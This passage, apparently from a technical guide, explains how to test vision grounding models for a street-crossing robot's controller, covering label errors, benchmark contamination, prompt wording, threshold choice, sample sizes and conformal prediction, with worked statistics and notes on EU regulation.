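Collecting equal numbers of images from common and rare conditions makes the overall average error rate misleading, so the team should report each condition separately. If it also wants an average for deployment, it can multiply each condition's error rate by that condition's share of the robot's working time and add the results. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.2% by day and 3% at night, and half the test images are from the night. The plain average is 1.6%, but a robot that works at night only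 a tenth of the time would have an expected rate of 0.48%.

That lower figure is correct as an average, but the robot is no safer at night. With the per-condition results, the team can approve the robot for daytime only, as with the taxiing aircraft that did far better in bright light than in the dark. If the team can't find enough images for a condition, it can also exclude that condition from the operating domain.

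Before running the model, the team should write down which labelled images and phrases it will test. Someone who has already seen the results can easily decide that a failed image was "unrepresentative".

### Images in which the object is absent

In many phrase benchmarks, including RefCOCO, every phrase matches an object in the image, so these benchmarks can't measure a model's false-positive rate. Nwankwo and colleagues list four benchmarks that include phrases with no matching object: gRefCOCO, OmniLabel, D³ and OVDEval.

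For the crossing robot, "green pedestrian signal" can be false in several ways, and the labelled set needs all of them:

- The pedestrian signal is there and is red.
- The signal is switched off, or a bus hides it.
- There is no signal in view.
- Something else is green, such as a signal for cars, a cycle signal, a pharmacy sign or a reflection in a window.

Driving datasets vary in how many images of this sort they offer. In one dataset from the street-scene survey, 38% of the training images had no traffic light but only 14% of the test images did not, so a team that used only the test images would get a much smaller share.

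An image without a label for "traffic light" may still contain a traffic light. If the team sorts images into "present" and "absent" by their labels alone, it will count a model's correct detection of an unlabelled light as a false positive. People have to look at the images without the label before the team counts them as "absent".

### Images the model saw in training

A model may do well on a test image because it was trained on that image, perhaps with the same label. This is hard to rule out for downloaded models, since their training data often includes the popular benchmarks. In *RT-DETR-World*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an open-vocabulary detector on 1.1 million samples from five sources, including COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. RefCOCO's photographs also come from COCO, so testing this detector on RefCOCO could mean testing it on images from its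 training data, even though that data contains no RefCOCO phrases.

Zhang and colleagues published their sources, but a robot builder using a model such as CLIP has no practical way to search its training images for a particular junction. Overlap may also be indirect. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, to write descriptions of the COCO objects, so anything it had learnt from benchmarks could also have influenced the detector.

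The simplest protection is to use photographs taken after the model's release and never put online. If the model runs on a company's servers, the team should also check whether the company may train on images it receives. To see whether older public images are inflating the score, the team can photograph similar scenes and compare the results. A much lower score on the new photographs suggests that they are, although the new photographs may just be harder. Guo (2026) notes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that researchers who collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-classification collection, using the original procedure found lower accuracy for every model.

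### Wrong and missing labels

Reviewers who recheck well-known benchmarks tend to find many mistakes. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked the validation and test parts of RefCOCO and its variants by hand. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four detection datasets, including the driving sets KITTI and Cityscapes.

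| Benchmark | Errors found |
|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 14% of annotations faulty |
| RefCOCO+ | 24% of annotations faulty |
| RefCOCOg | 5% of annotations faulty |
| KITTI | 41.5% of visible objects unlabelled; about 3.4% of labels with the wrong class |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% of visible objects unlabelled; about 2.4% of labels with the wrong class |

The KITTI figure overstates the problem for some purposes, because it includes areas that the original annotators deliberately marked "don't care" and because most of the missing objects are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that people largely agreed on, the missing objects came to 2.4% of the original number of labels. But the crossing robot may well face a signal under 40 pixels high on the far side of a wide road.

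Missing labels can change which model looks best. On KITTI's original labels, Grounding DINO had a mean average precision of 29.2 out of 100, and RT-DETR-L, a detector fine-tuned for the dataset, had 78.5. With the new labels, Grounding DINO rose to 39.4 and RT-DETR-L fell to 27.3. Many of Grounding DINO's apparent false alarms were probably real objects. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings are largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI a team choosing between these two models would have picked RT-DETR-L with the original labels and Grounding DINO with the new ones.

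Faulty labels in RefCOCO had a smaller effect on scores. After Chen and colleagues removed them, CogVLM-Grounding's score rose from 92.44% to 94.58%. These figures imply that the model's answers had matched about four in five of the removed labels. Some of those labels had harmless faults, such as a typo in the phrase. In other cases the model may have made the same mistake as the annotator and been marked correct. Researchers still use the RefCOCO family of datasets. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) tests on all three datasets and attributes part of the remaining error to their labels.

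Teams that want a hard test like to collect images that a model gets wrong, but this greatly raises the share of wrong labels. A model's correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Guo measured this on ImageNet, where reviewers had found that 11.1% of the 50,000 validation labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of hard image a team would want. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

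Careful annotation can undo some of this. For ImageNet-A, a published image set, annotators picked clear pictures of single objects from images that a classifier had got wrong. Guo's audit found wrong labels in about 10% of ImageNet-A's images, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

### What a 2% label-error rate hides

Suppose a model is wrong about a true-or-false proposition in 1% of images, and the labels are wrong in 2%. The team can only count how often model and label disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the disagreement rate is

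0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.96%.

The model's measured accuracy is therefore about 97%, although its real accuracy is 99%. A perfect model would get 98%.

The team can subtract the label errors reliably only if it knows their rate precisely. With a disagreement rate *d* and a label-error rate *l*, the independence assumption gives a model error rate of (*d* − *l*) / (1 − 2*l*), which is 1% here. But if the team audited 500 labels and found ten wrong, the true label-error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%, and the model's error rate anywhere from 0 to 1.9%.

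It is also doubtful that the model's errors are independent of the labelling errors, because a small, blurred signal is hard for people and models alike. Without that assumption, a disagreement rate of 3% fits any model error rate from 1% (if the model and the labels are never wrong on the same image) to 5% (if the model repeats every labelling mistake). In general, the model's error rate can be as high as *d* + *l*. Even if the model agreed with every label, the team could not claim an error rate below 2%, because the model would be wrong wherever the labels are.

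*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of telephone speech, states this limit openly. Each label rests on two sources of evidence. A listener checked 197 clips and found that the labels were 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed, 93.5% accurate where they did not, and 97.1% accurate overall. A model that scored much higher than 97.1% would be agreeing with labelling errors. Three of the listener's own verdicts also turned out to be wrong.

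The distortion is greater for the figures a controller depends on. The robot waiting through 20 red frames needed a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. If 400 of 1,000 test images show a green light and 2% of the labels in each group are wrong, 8 green lights will be labelled "not green". A model with that false-positive rate and 90% recall will correctly report about 7 of them as green, and the test will count these as false positives. The measured rate will be about 1.3%, or 25 times the real one.

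Labelling errors cause a similar problem when measuring recall on rare objects. In simulations where 10% of patients had a disease, *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found that these errors distorted a diagnostic model's measured recall much more than its measured accuracy on healthy patients. The same arithmetic applies to a robot. If 100 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian and annotators wrongly label 2% of the other 900 "pedestrian", 118 images carry the label. A model that is right on 98% of images both with and without pedestrians will report one in about 98 of those 118, so its measured recall will be 83% instead of 98%.

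To find the false positives for "green", the team only has to recheck the labels of images for which the model answers "green", including those where the label agrees. In the example, that is under 400 of the 1,000 images. If the team rechecks only the disagreements, it corrects the label errors that lower the model's score but leaves the ones that raise it.

People rechecking the labels shouldn't see the old label or the model's answer. Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who saw a proposed class with annotators who didn't. Seeing the proposal raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but they found no such effect on KITTI. They collected at least 11 votes per object and kept the distribution of votes. A split vote is useful for a controller because if people can't agree whether the signal is green, "uncertain" is probably the right answer.

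### The phrase is part of the input

A test result applies only to the phrase tested. Changing "green traffic light" to "the light is green" afterwards changes one of the model's two inputs. Pro-Bench shows how much rewording can affect results.

Nwankwo and colleagues wrote 515 queries for their robot-camera frames, in the way an operator might describe a target. The queries name an object, or describe its attributes, its position relative to other things, its use, its state or its parts. Others exclude something or combine several requirements. Each query comes in three forms:

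1. the original phrase, for example "a tunnel ventilation fan on the ceiling"
2. a short label, "ventilation fan"
3. the original phrase after the words "a photo of"

They ran all 16 configurations on each form. Ten did best with short labels, five with "a photo of", and one, YOLOE-X, with the original phrase. The table shows mean average precision for six of the configurations.

| Configuration | Short label | Original phrase | With "a photo of" | Objects found with every wording |
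|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3-Lite | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.541 | 84.7% |
| OWLv2, large | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.569 | 48.2% |
| OmDet-T | 0.454 | 0.431 | 0.363 | 24.3% |
| SAM 3 | 0.440 | 0.417 | 0.044 | 2.4% |
| YOLOE-X | 0.188 | 0.274 | 0.264 | 7.2% |
| Grounding DINO, better of two | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.177 | 8.2% |

Adding three harmless-looking words to the phrase lowered SAM 3's score from 0.417 to 0.044 but barely changed OWLv2's. SAM 3 is designed for short noun phrases, which partly explains the drop. But the same words improved Grounding DINO's score, so no single style of phrase suits every model.

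The last column shows what Nwankwo and colleagues call prompt-consistent recall. For object *i* and wording *k*, let *r*ᵢₖ be 1 if the model draws a box that overlaps the true one by at least half, and 0 otherwise. The product of *r*ᵢₖ over all wordings is 1 only if the model finds the object every time, and the score is the average of these products over all objects. OmDet-T and SAM 3 have nearly the same precision on the original phrases, but OmDet-T's prompt-consistent recall is ten times as high. When SAM 3 does find an object with every wording, its boxes are almost identical, so its difficulty is in recognising what the phrase refers to.

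Three features of Pro-Bench limit its usefulness to a robot builder. Its short labels make the task easier because they leave out details such as colour, position and state. "Traffic light" may well work better than "green traffic light", but a robot can't use the short label alone to decide when to cross. A controller could find the signal with the short label and have a second model judge its colour, in which case the team should test the two together. Nwankwo and colleagues also use confidence scores only to rank boxes, whereas a controller compares scores with fixed thresholds, and a new wording could move a score across a threshold even if the box stays the same. Finally, prompt-consistent recall doesn't penalise false alarms.

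The crossing robot's builders can run a more direct test. They write several wordings of each proposition, test them all on the same images at the real thresholds, and count how often the truth value changes from one wording to another, including on images where nothing is green. Then they choose one wording and use only that. This matters especially if a language model writes the controller, as in Yang and colleagues' demonstration, since it may phrase the same condition differently next time. The program can reject any condition whose wording isn't on a list of tested phrases.

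### What the rules require of test data

The most specific legal text is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. *Recital 67*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, applies these requirements to labels too. Developers must also keep track of how they collected the data and where it came from (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*). Under paragraph 4, the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work, so a web benchmark alone would be hard to defend. The article sets no numerical limit on label errors.

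These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the quality criteria for data in place.

For most robots, the same amendment made a bigger change by moving machinery to a part of the Act where Article 10 no longer applies directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. Its current requirements for test data are modest. For autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, the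 technical file should describe, where appropriate, the data and the testing and validation processes.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

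Robot builders can borrow from the car industry. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as when a detector misreads a signal in low sun. Developers following it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and look for hazardous ones that nobody has thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, a dataset has its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Both documents are for road vehicles, so a delivery robot on the pavement is outside their formal scope.

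AMLAS, a free guide published by the University of York in 2021, covers autonomous systems in general. Developers who follow it set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. For the crossing robot, a sampling plan would meet most of the requirements for relevance, completeness and balance, and a label audit would address accuracy. AMLAS also separates the data used to build and tune the model from the verification data, which developers should not see while they are still working on the model.

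## Measuring accuracy and setting the thresholds

Once the team has its labelled images and phrases, it runs the grounding model on them, compares the results with the labels and picks the two thresholds. The crossing controller's thresholds, 0.45 and 0.2, come from a test of this kind that Yang and colleagues ran on Argoverse.

### The Argoverse test

The test has five steps:

1. Run Grounded-SAM on the driving scenes, asking for objects such as crosswalks, traffic lights and cars.
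2. Pair the score of each result with the dataset's label.
3. For a possible true threshold *t*, take every result that scores above *t* and work out what share of them is right. Repeat for other values of *t* and plot accuracy against threshold.
4. Do the same for the false threshold *f*, with the results that score below *f*.
5. Choose a value from each plot.

At *t* = 0.45, 98.3% of the "true" answers were right, and at *f* = 0.2, 97.5% of the "false" answers were right. The red light that Grounded-SAM misclassified as green scored 0.4, between the two thresholds, so the robot stayed still.

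The test was a proof of concept. Yang and colleagues don't report how many images they used or give a confidence interval, so 97.5% could mean 39 right answers out of 40 or 1,950 out of 2,000. They also give one figure for all the objects together, so the accuracy for traffic lights may be much lower.

The accuracy of "false" answers also depends on how many absent objects the team asks about. If a model misses 50 cars and correctly reports "no car" in 950 other images, its "false" answers are 95% accurate. If the team then adds 9,000 easy questions about things that are never in the street, and the model answers them all correctly, the figure rises to 99.5%, even though the model still misses the same 50 cars.

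A "true" answer can also be right by accident. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) describes tests in a robot simulator with a target object hidden behind similar objects. Grounding DINO's average confidence score was 0.40 with either three or twelve objects in front, although with twelve the target was visible in only 12% of scenes. When the target was hidden, the score still exceeded 0.35 in 91% of scenes, and none of those boxes was on the target.

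At a crossing, a bus may hide the pedestrian signal while a green signal for cars stays in view. If the model mistakes the car signal for the pedestrian signal, and the pedestrian signal happens to be green too, a test of the truth value alone will count the answer as correct. The team should also check that the model's box is on the right signal.

### Newer detectors

*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes a progression from Grounding DINO, the detector in Grounded-SAM, through OWLv2, YOLO-World and YOLOE to SAM 3. Carion and colleagues compared some of these detectors on a Meta benchmark that includes phrases for objects absent from the image. They counted only detections with confidence scores above 0.5, because people who use detectors also have to apply a threshold. On a 100-point measure that combines recognising and locating objects, Grounding DINO scored 3.4,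 OWLv2 16.9, SAM 3 55.7 and human annotators 74.0.

SAM 3 was also tested on whether it can tell if an object is in the image at all, which is closer to what a robot's controller needs. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random guesses, SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94. Meta made both the benchmark and SAM 3's training data, which probably favours SAM 3.

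Some of the newest models write their answers as text. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two that write coordinates for each object found and "None" for a category that is absent. Across 30 benchmarks, the more accurate one averaged 72.4%, about level with OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra at 71.4%. The faster one averaged 61.8%, ahead of an earlier fast model, LocateAnything, at 53.3%.

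Boxes written as text don't come with a confidence score, so the builder has to compute one before setting a threshold. The choice of score affects measured accuracy. In *DetPO* (2026), which adapts general vision-language models for detection, scores from a separate image-text matcher lowered mean average precision from 19.4 to 16.4, while scores computed from the model's own output probabilities raised it to 21.6.

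A team that changes detectors also has to set new thresholds. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) searched for the best threshold for each of several detectors and found 0.2 for OWLv2 and Grounded SAM 2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World. Yang and colleagues used 0.2 differently, as the score below which an object counted as absent. Much of this difference comes from their aims, since the search aimed for the best balance between missed objects and false alarms, while Yang and colleagues wanted "true" answers to be right nearly every time.

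### What a score means

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers. Of all detections with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% should be correct. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, found that the scores of three open-vocabulary detectors depend heavily on the size of the object. These are their averages for Grounding DINO on everyday photographs:

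| Size of object | Average score |
|---|---|
| Under 32 × 32 pixels | 0.18 |
| In between | 0.32 |
| At least 96 × 96 pixels | 0.52 |

With thresholds of 0.45 and 0.2, a typical large object would count as present, a medium one as uncertain and a small one as absent. A low score on a distant signal only makes the robot wait if the condition is "the light is green", but a low score on a distant car is dangerous if the condition is "no car is coming", because a car that scores 0.18 counts as absent.

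The wording of the phrase also affects the score. When Soon and Hsieh replaced specific phrases such as "a dog" with "an object", the average score for the same objects fell from 0.40 to 0.19. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of detectors in farming, gives an example in which the same object may score 0.78 with one phrase and 0.15 with another. The crossing controller would treat the first score as "true" and the second as "false".

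Platt scaling is a common way to repair scores. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply it to models that control robots directly. The team fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on labelled data so that

*g*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ac* + *b*))

comes as close as possible to the observed frequency of success at each score *c*. This makes scores easier to interpret. But when *a* is positive, a higher score stays higher after the conversion, so any threshold on the new scale accepts the same detections as some threshold on the old one. The model makes the same mistakes.

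Fitting separate curves can help more, because it changes how the groups compare. Zollo and Zemel fit one for each dimension of the robot's movement, and a team could fit one for each size of object. However, when Soon and Hsieh tried the best possible threshold for each size, F1 rose by 0.102 for large objects and by only 0.001 for small ones. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. For a small, distant object such as a signal across a wide road, a longer lens may help more than a new threshold.

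### Fewer errors or fewer uncertain answers

Raising the true threshold removes false positives, but it also turns correct "true" answers into uncertain ones. Suppose the team gets these results on 1,000 images, of which 400 show a green light:

| True threshold | Green lights called true | Other images called true | Share of "true" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 380 | 36 | 91.3% |
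| 0.45 | 360 | 18 | 95.2% |
| 0.55 | 300 | 6 | 98.0% |
| 0.65 | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |

With a threshold of 0.65, the robot fails to act on half the green lights. If those failures are scattered, it will probably recognise the light a frame or two later. But if they all come from a few crossings with dim lamps, it may wait there until someone retrieves it.

The percentages in the last column are averages over all answers above the threshold, including those with very high scores. Between 0.45 and 0.55, 60 answers are right and 12 are wrong, an accuracy of only 83%. A robot with a threshold of 0.45 acts on these answers as readily as on one with a score of 0.9. The 98.3% from Argoverse is also an average, so it doesn't show how reliable Grounded-SAM is at scores just above 0.45.

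It's safer to start from the error rate the controller can tolerate and take the lowest threshold that meets it. The robot that waits through 20 red frames needed a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. We can't tell whether any threshold in the table achieves that, since even one false positive in 600 images is 0.17%.

The false threshold involves a similar trade-off, except that no setting will make the robot hesitate over a car the detector misses completely, because that car scores zero. Lowering the threshold changes weak detections from "absent" to "uncertain", which can keep the robot from treating a car that scores 0.15 as absent.

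### Separate images for tuning and testing

Yang and colleagues read the accuracy from the same plots they used to choose the thresholds. This overstates the accuracy, because a threshold can score best partly by luck. Suppose a team tries ten combinations of model, phrase and threshold on 200 images, and each has a true accuracy of 95%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 97% on average. Luck matters less when the team compares only neighbouring thresholds on one plot, which make mostly the same errors, than when it also compares models and phrases.

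The usual remedy is to divide the labelled images into a tuning part and a test part, with different crossings in each. The team uses the tuning part to choose the model version, the wording, the image size and both thresholds. It then freezes those choices, runs the model once on the test part and reports the result. If the team changes a threshold because the result is too poor, the old test part becomes tuning data and the next test needs new images.

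*From Pixels to Concepts* follows this pattern, tuning thresholds on one dataset and keeping them fixed for another. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), a benchmark of how wording affects detectors, uses a threshold of 0.001 for every model instead of tuning. That works for comparing how models rank their detections, but a controller with such a low threshold would accept almost any detection.

If images are scarce, the team can use the same ones to choose a threshold and to guarantee it, provided that it pays for the number of options it tries. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, explain a method called learn-then-test. It treats each candidate threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise:

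1. The team sets a maximum error rate, say 1%, and the risk it will accept of approving an unsafe threshold, say 5%.
2. For each candidate, it calculates how likely a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would be to do at least as well on these images.
3. It approves the candidates for which that probability is small enough.

For a single candidate threshold, "small enough" means 5%, and 299 images without an error are sufficient. With ten candidates, the simplest correction divides the 5% among them, so each has to reach 0.5%, which takes 528 images without an error. The team can avoid needing the extra images by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first that fails, because each test can then use the full 5%.

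### How many images a test needs

Suppose the 97.5% for "false" answers came from 200 answers, five of them wrong. The exact 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is 94.3% to 99.2%. At the lower end, a model would have only a 2.5% chance of making as few as five errors. At the upper end, it would have only a 2.5% chance of making as many as five. More answers narrow the interval, though slowly:

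| Answers | Errors | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 86.8% to 99.9% |
| 200 | 5 | 94.3% to 99.2% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 96.7% to 98.1% |

With 200 answers, the guarantee for the five answers at the crossing could be as low as 74%, compared with the 88% that Yang and colleagues' formula gives.

The arithmetic is simpler when the model makes no errors. If its true error rate is *e*, the probability of no errors in *n* independent images is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*. If the model makes no errors on 300 images, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. The table gives approximate numbers for stricter requirements and for tests in which the model makes one error.

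| Error rate to rule out | Images needed with no errors | Images needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These numbers include only images in which the error could occur. For a false-positive rate on red lights, those are images of red lights. To show that the rate is below 1% for rain at night, the team needs about 300 images of red lights on rainy nights.

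The last row gives the test that the delivery robot from the earlier example would need to pass to show an accuracy of 0.9999. A model that only just meets the requirement would probably fail it. With a true error rate of 0.01%, the model makes three errors on average in 30,000 images and has a 5% chance of making none. A model ten times better would still fail about a quarter of the time. The labels would also have to be almost free of errors. Most teams will have to settle for a weaker claim or redesign the controller so that it depends less on single answers.

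### Frames from the same place

All these numbers are valid only if the images are independent. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so a thousand frames from one crossing provide much less evidence than a thousand photographs of different crossings.

*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) gives a worked example from robots' estimates of their own position. The errors of consecutive laser scans have a correlation of 0.99. The usual formula, which ignores this correlation, gives an interval of ±0.06 cm for the average error over 1,000 scans. Allowing for the correlation multiplies the variance by 179 and widens the interval to ±0.83 cm, because the 1,000 scans give about as much information as six independent ones.

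Detection errors may be less correlated than that, so a team has to measure the effect on its own data. One way is a cluster bootstrap. If the data covers 200 crossings, a program draws 200 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate over all the frames from each crossing drawn. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses this method on 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving images, because they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which tests models that predict video, resamples whole videos because its 27,000 trials come from 704 videos.

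Asking several questions about one photograph creates the same problem. *LexiDet-OVD* reports a small test in which the detector OWL-ViT received 17,947 queries for objects that, according to the labels, were absent. It returned at least one box for 649 of them, or 3.6%. All the queries concern just 100 photographs, so this rate is less precise than one would expect from the number of queries.

The bootstrap fails when the model makes no errors, since every resample then has an error rate of zero and the interval has no width. The team can count crossings instead. Suppose it has 30 frames of a red light from each of 200 crossings, and the model gets all 6,000 right. If errors were independent between frames, this would rule out a false-positive rate above 0.05%. If errors come from permanent features such as a green shop sign, the test has only 200 independent cases, and up to 1.5% of crossings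 could still have a feature that causes errors.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled images to turn scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, set out the most economical version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a model gives each image a probability *q* for "green", "red" and "off". The team then does the following:

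1. It chooses a miss rate *α*, such as 10%.
2. For each of *m* labelled images that played no part in training, it calculates *s* = 1 − *q*(right answer). A high *s* means that the model gave the right answer a low probability.
3. It sorts these values and takes the one in position (1 − *α*)(*m* + 1), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new image, it keeps every answer for which 1 − *q* is no higher than the cut-off.

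Take nine labelled images with these values of *s*:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60

With *α* = 10%, the position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the cut-off is 0.60 and every answer with a probability of at least 0.40 stays in the set. A new image with probabilities of 0.90 for green, 0.08 for red and 0.02 for off gives the set {green}, and the robot may cross. An image with probabilities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, in the same order, gives {green, red}, which the controller treats as uncertain.

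The guarantee comes from ranking the new image's value of *s* together with the other nine. If all ten images come from the same distribution, the new value is equally likely to hold any rank. The set leaves out the right answer only if the new value is the largest, which has a probability of one in ten. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a poor model produces larger sets.

The method needs at least 1/*α* − 1 images, which is 19 for *α* = 5%. With only nine images, step 3 would require the tenth of nine values, so the method has to keep every answer. Simeone and Romano give 10/*α* to 100/*α* as typical, which is 200 to 2,000 images for a miss rate of 5%.

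The 90% is an average over all images, so it can combine 95% by day with 70% at night. More seriously for a controller, the guarantee covers all the sets, while the robot acts only on those with a single answer. Suppose the only possible answers are red and green, and 800 of 1,000 sets contain both, so they automatically include the right answer. If 100 of the other 200 are wrong, the sets still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but half the answers the robot acts on are wrong.

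The crossing robot's builders can get a more useful guarantee by applying the same argument to red lights alone. They run the model on *m* images of red lights and set the true threshold at the highest score for "green" among them. The probability that a new red light scores higher is then at most 1/(*m* + 1). With 1,999 images, this is the required 0.05%.

This is an average over all the sets of 1,999 images that the team might have collected, and its own set may be unlucky. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, the team needs about 6,000 independent images, the same number as for a test without errors. With this method, a green light mislabelled as red can only raise the threshold, which makes the robot wait more often than necessary but doesn't make it less safe.

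### An error level for each image

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied conformal prediction to a robot's perception. They added a layer to CLIP's image encoder to give a probability for each class of object, then ran the model on 542 images from Carla, a driving simulator. The images contained about 3,000 objects, such as stop signs, cars and pedestrians. For each object they calculated 1 − *q*(right class), as in the steps above.

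They depart from the standard method by not fixing *α* in advance, because they want a single answer for every object and a probability that it is right. For each new object, they set the cut-off at 1 minus the second-highest probability, which leaves only the top class in the set. They then find the share of calibration values below that cut-off, which they call a theoretical lower bound on the probability of a correct answer. The robot goes ahead if this share is at least 0.7 and otherwise takes another image.

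This gives odd results for the nine values above. In the image with 0.48 for green and 0.45 for red, the second-highest probability is 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.55. Eight of the nine values are below that cut-off, so the "lower bound" for green is 89%, even though the model gives green and red nearly equal probabilities.

With two classes, it's possible to prove that the values can't all be lower bounds:

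1. Suppose a classifier chooses between red and green and is right on 90% of the calibration images. It is right whenever the true class has a probability above 0.5, so 90% of the calibration values are below 0.5.
2. On a new image, the second-highest probability is at most 0.5. The cut-off is therefore at least 0.5, and the image gets a value of at least 90%, even if the model is split 51 to 49.
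3. Clearer images get more than 90%, so the average value is above 90%.
4. If every value were a true lower bound, their average could not exceed the classifier's overall accuracy, which is 90%. Some of the values must be too high.

The standard guarantee fails here because it holds only for an error level that the team fixes before seeing the new image. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) both state this limit. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) addresses a milder case, in which someone changes the level for all future images after looking at the results, perhaps because the robot waits too often. It uses a confidence band that holds for every level at once. With 3,000 independent values, a standard band of this kind extends about 2.5 percentage points on each side. The band doesn't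 help if the level depends on the new image itself.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers Bhatt and colleagues' situation, where the set size is fixed and the error level has to adapt. It uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the new image comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A large e-value is therefore evidence against a candidate answer. One simple version divides the candidate's *s* by the average of all ten values, including its own. For "red" in the near-tie, that is 0.55 / 0.215 = 2.56, so "red" drops out of the set at an error level of 1/2.56, or 39%.

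| Probabilities (green, red, off) | Value for "green" by Bhatt and colleagues' method | Value for "green" with e-values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.48, 0.45, 0.07 | 89% | 61% |

The e-value figures are valid only on average over many images. The true miss rate for a single image can be higher than the stated level, but the ratio of the true rate to the stated level averages at most 1. The method is also very cautious. In this simple version, the stated error level can never fall below the average of the values, so a robot that needs an error level of 0.05% could hardly ever act.

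The calibration by Bhatt and colleagues has two smaller problems. Objects in the same simulated image share the same light and viewpoint, so 3,000 objects provide fewer than 3,000 independent cases. They also define their bound as applying to the probability of identifying every object in an image correctly, but they calibrate one object at a time, and their images contain between five and six objects on average.

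Their value can still be useful as an ordinary score. A team can fix the rule "act if the value is at least 0.7", run it on new labelled images and count the errors. Bhatt and colleagues report measurements of this kind from Carla:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Average number of extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 84.2% | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 3.65 |

Accuracy is above the threshold in every row, as it should be if the threshold is a lower bound, and each gain in accuracy takes the robot more time. But 12, 16 and 18 correct answers out of 19 would produce exactly these percentages, so the test may have been very small. If it was, the 95% interval for the last row runs from 74% to 99.9%, which is too wide to confirm an accuracy of 90%.

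## Checking that the labelled images match the deployment

The tests in the last section measure accuracy on labelled images. To apply the result to the robot, the team also needs evidence that the robot's own images are similar enough to the labelled ones.

### Where the guarantee depends on the match

Yang and colleagues assume that the validation images come from the same distribution as the images in the robot's task environment, and that the model therefore performs consistently on both. They call this requirement Assumption 0.

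Let *x* be an image and *y* the right answer to a proposition about it, such as "the light is green". Labelled pairs (*x*, *y*) come from a distribution *P* and deployment pairs from a distribution *Q*. The guarantee for the crossing uses 0.975, the accuracy measured on labelled images, as the probability that each answer is right while the robot is operating. This assumes that *P* = *Q*, because the accuracy was measured under *P* and the guarantee needs the probability under *Q*.

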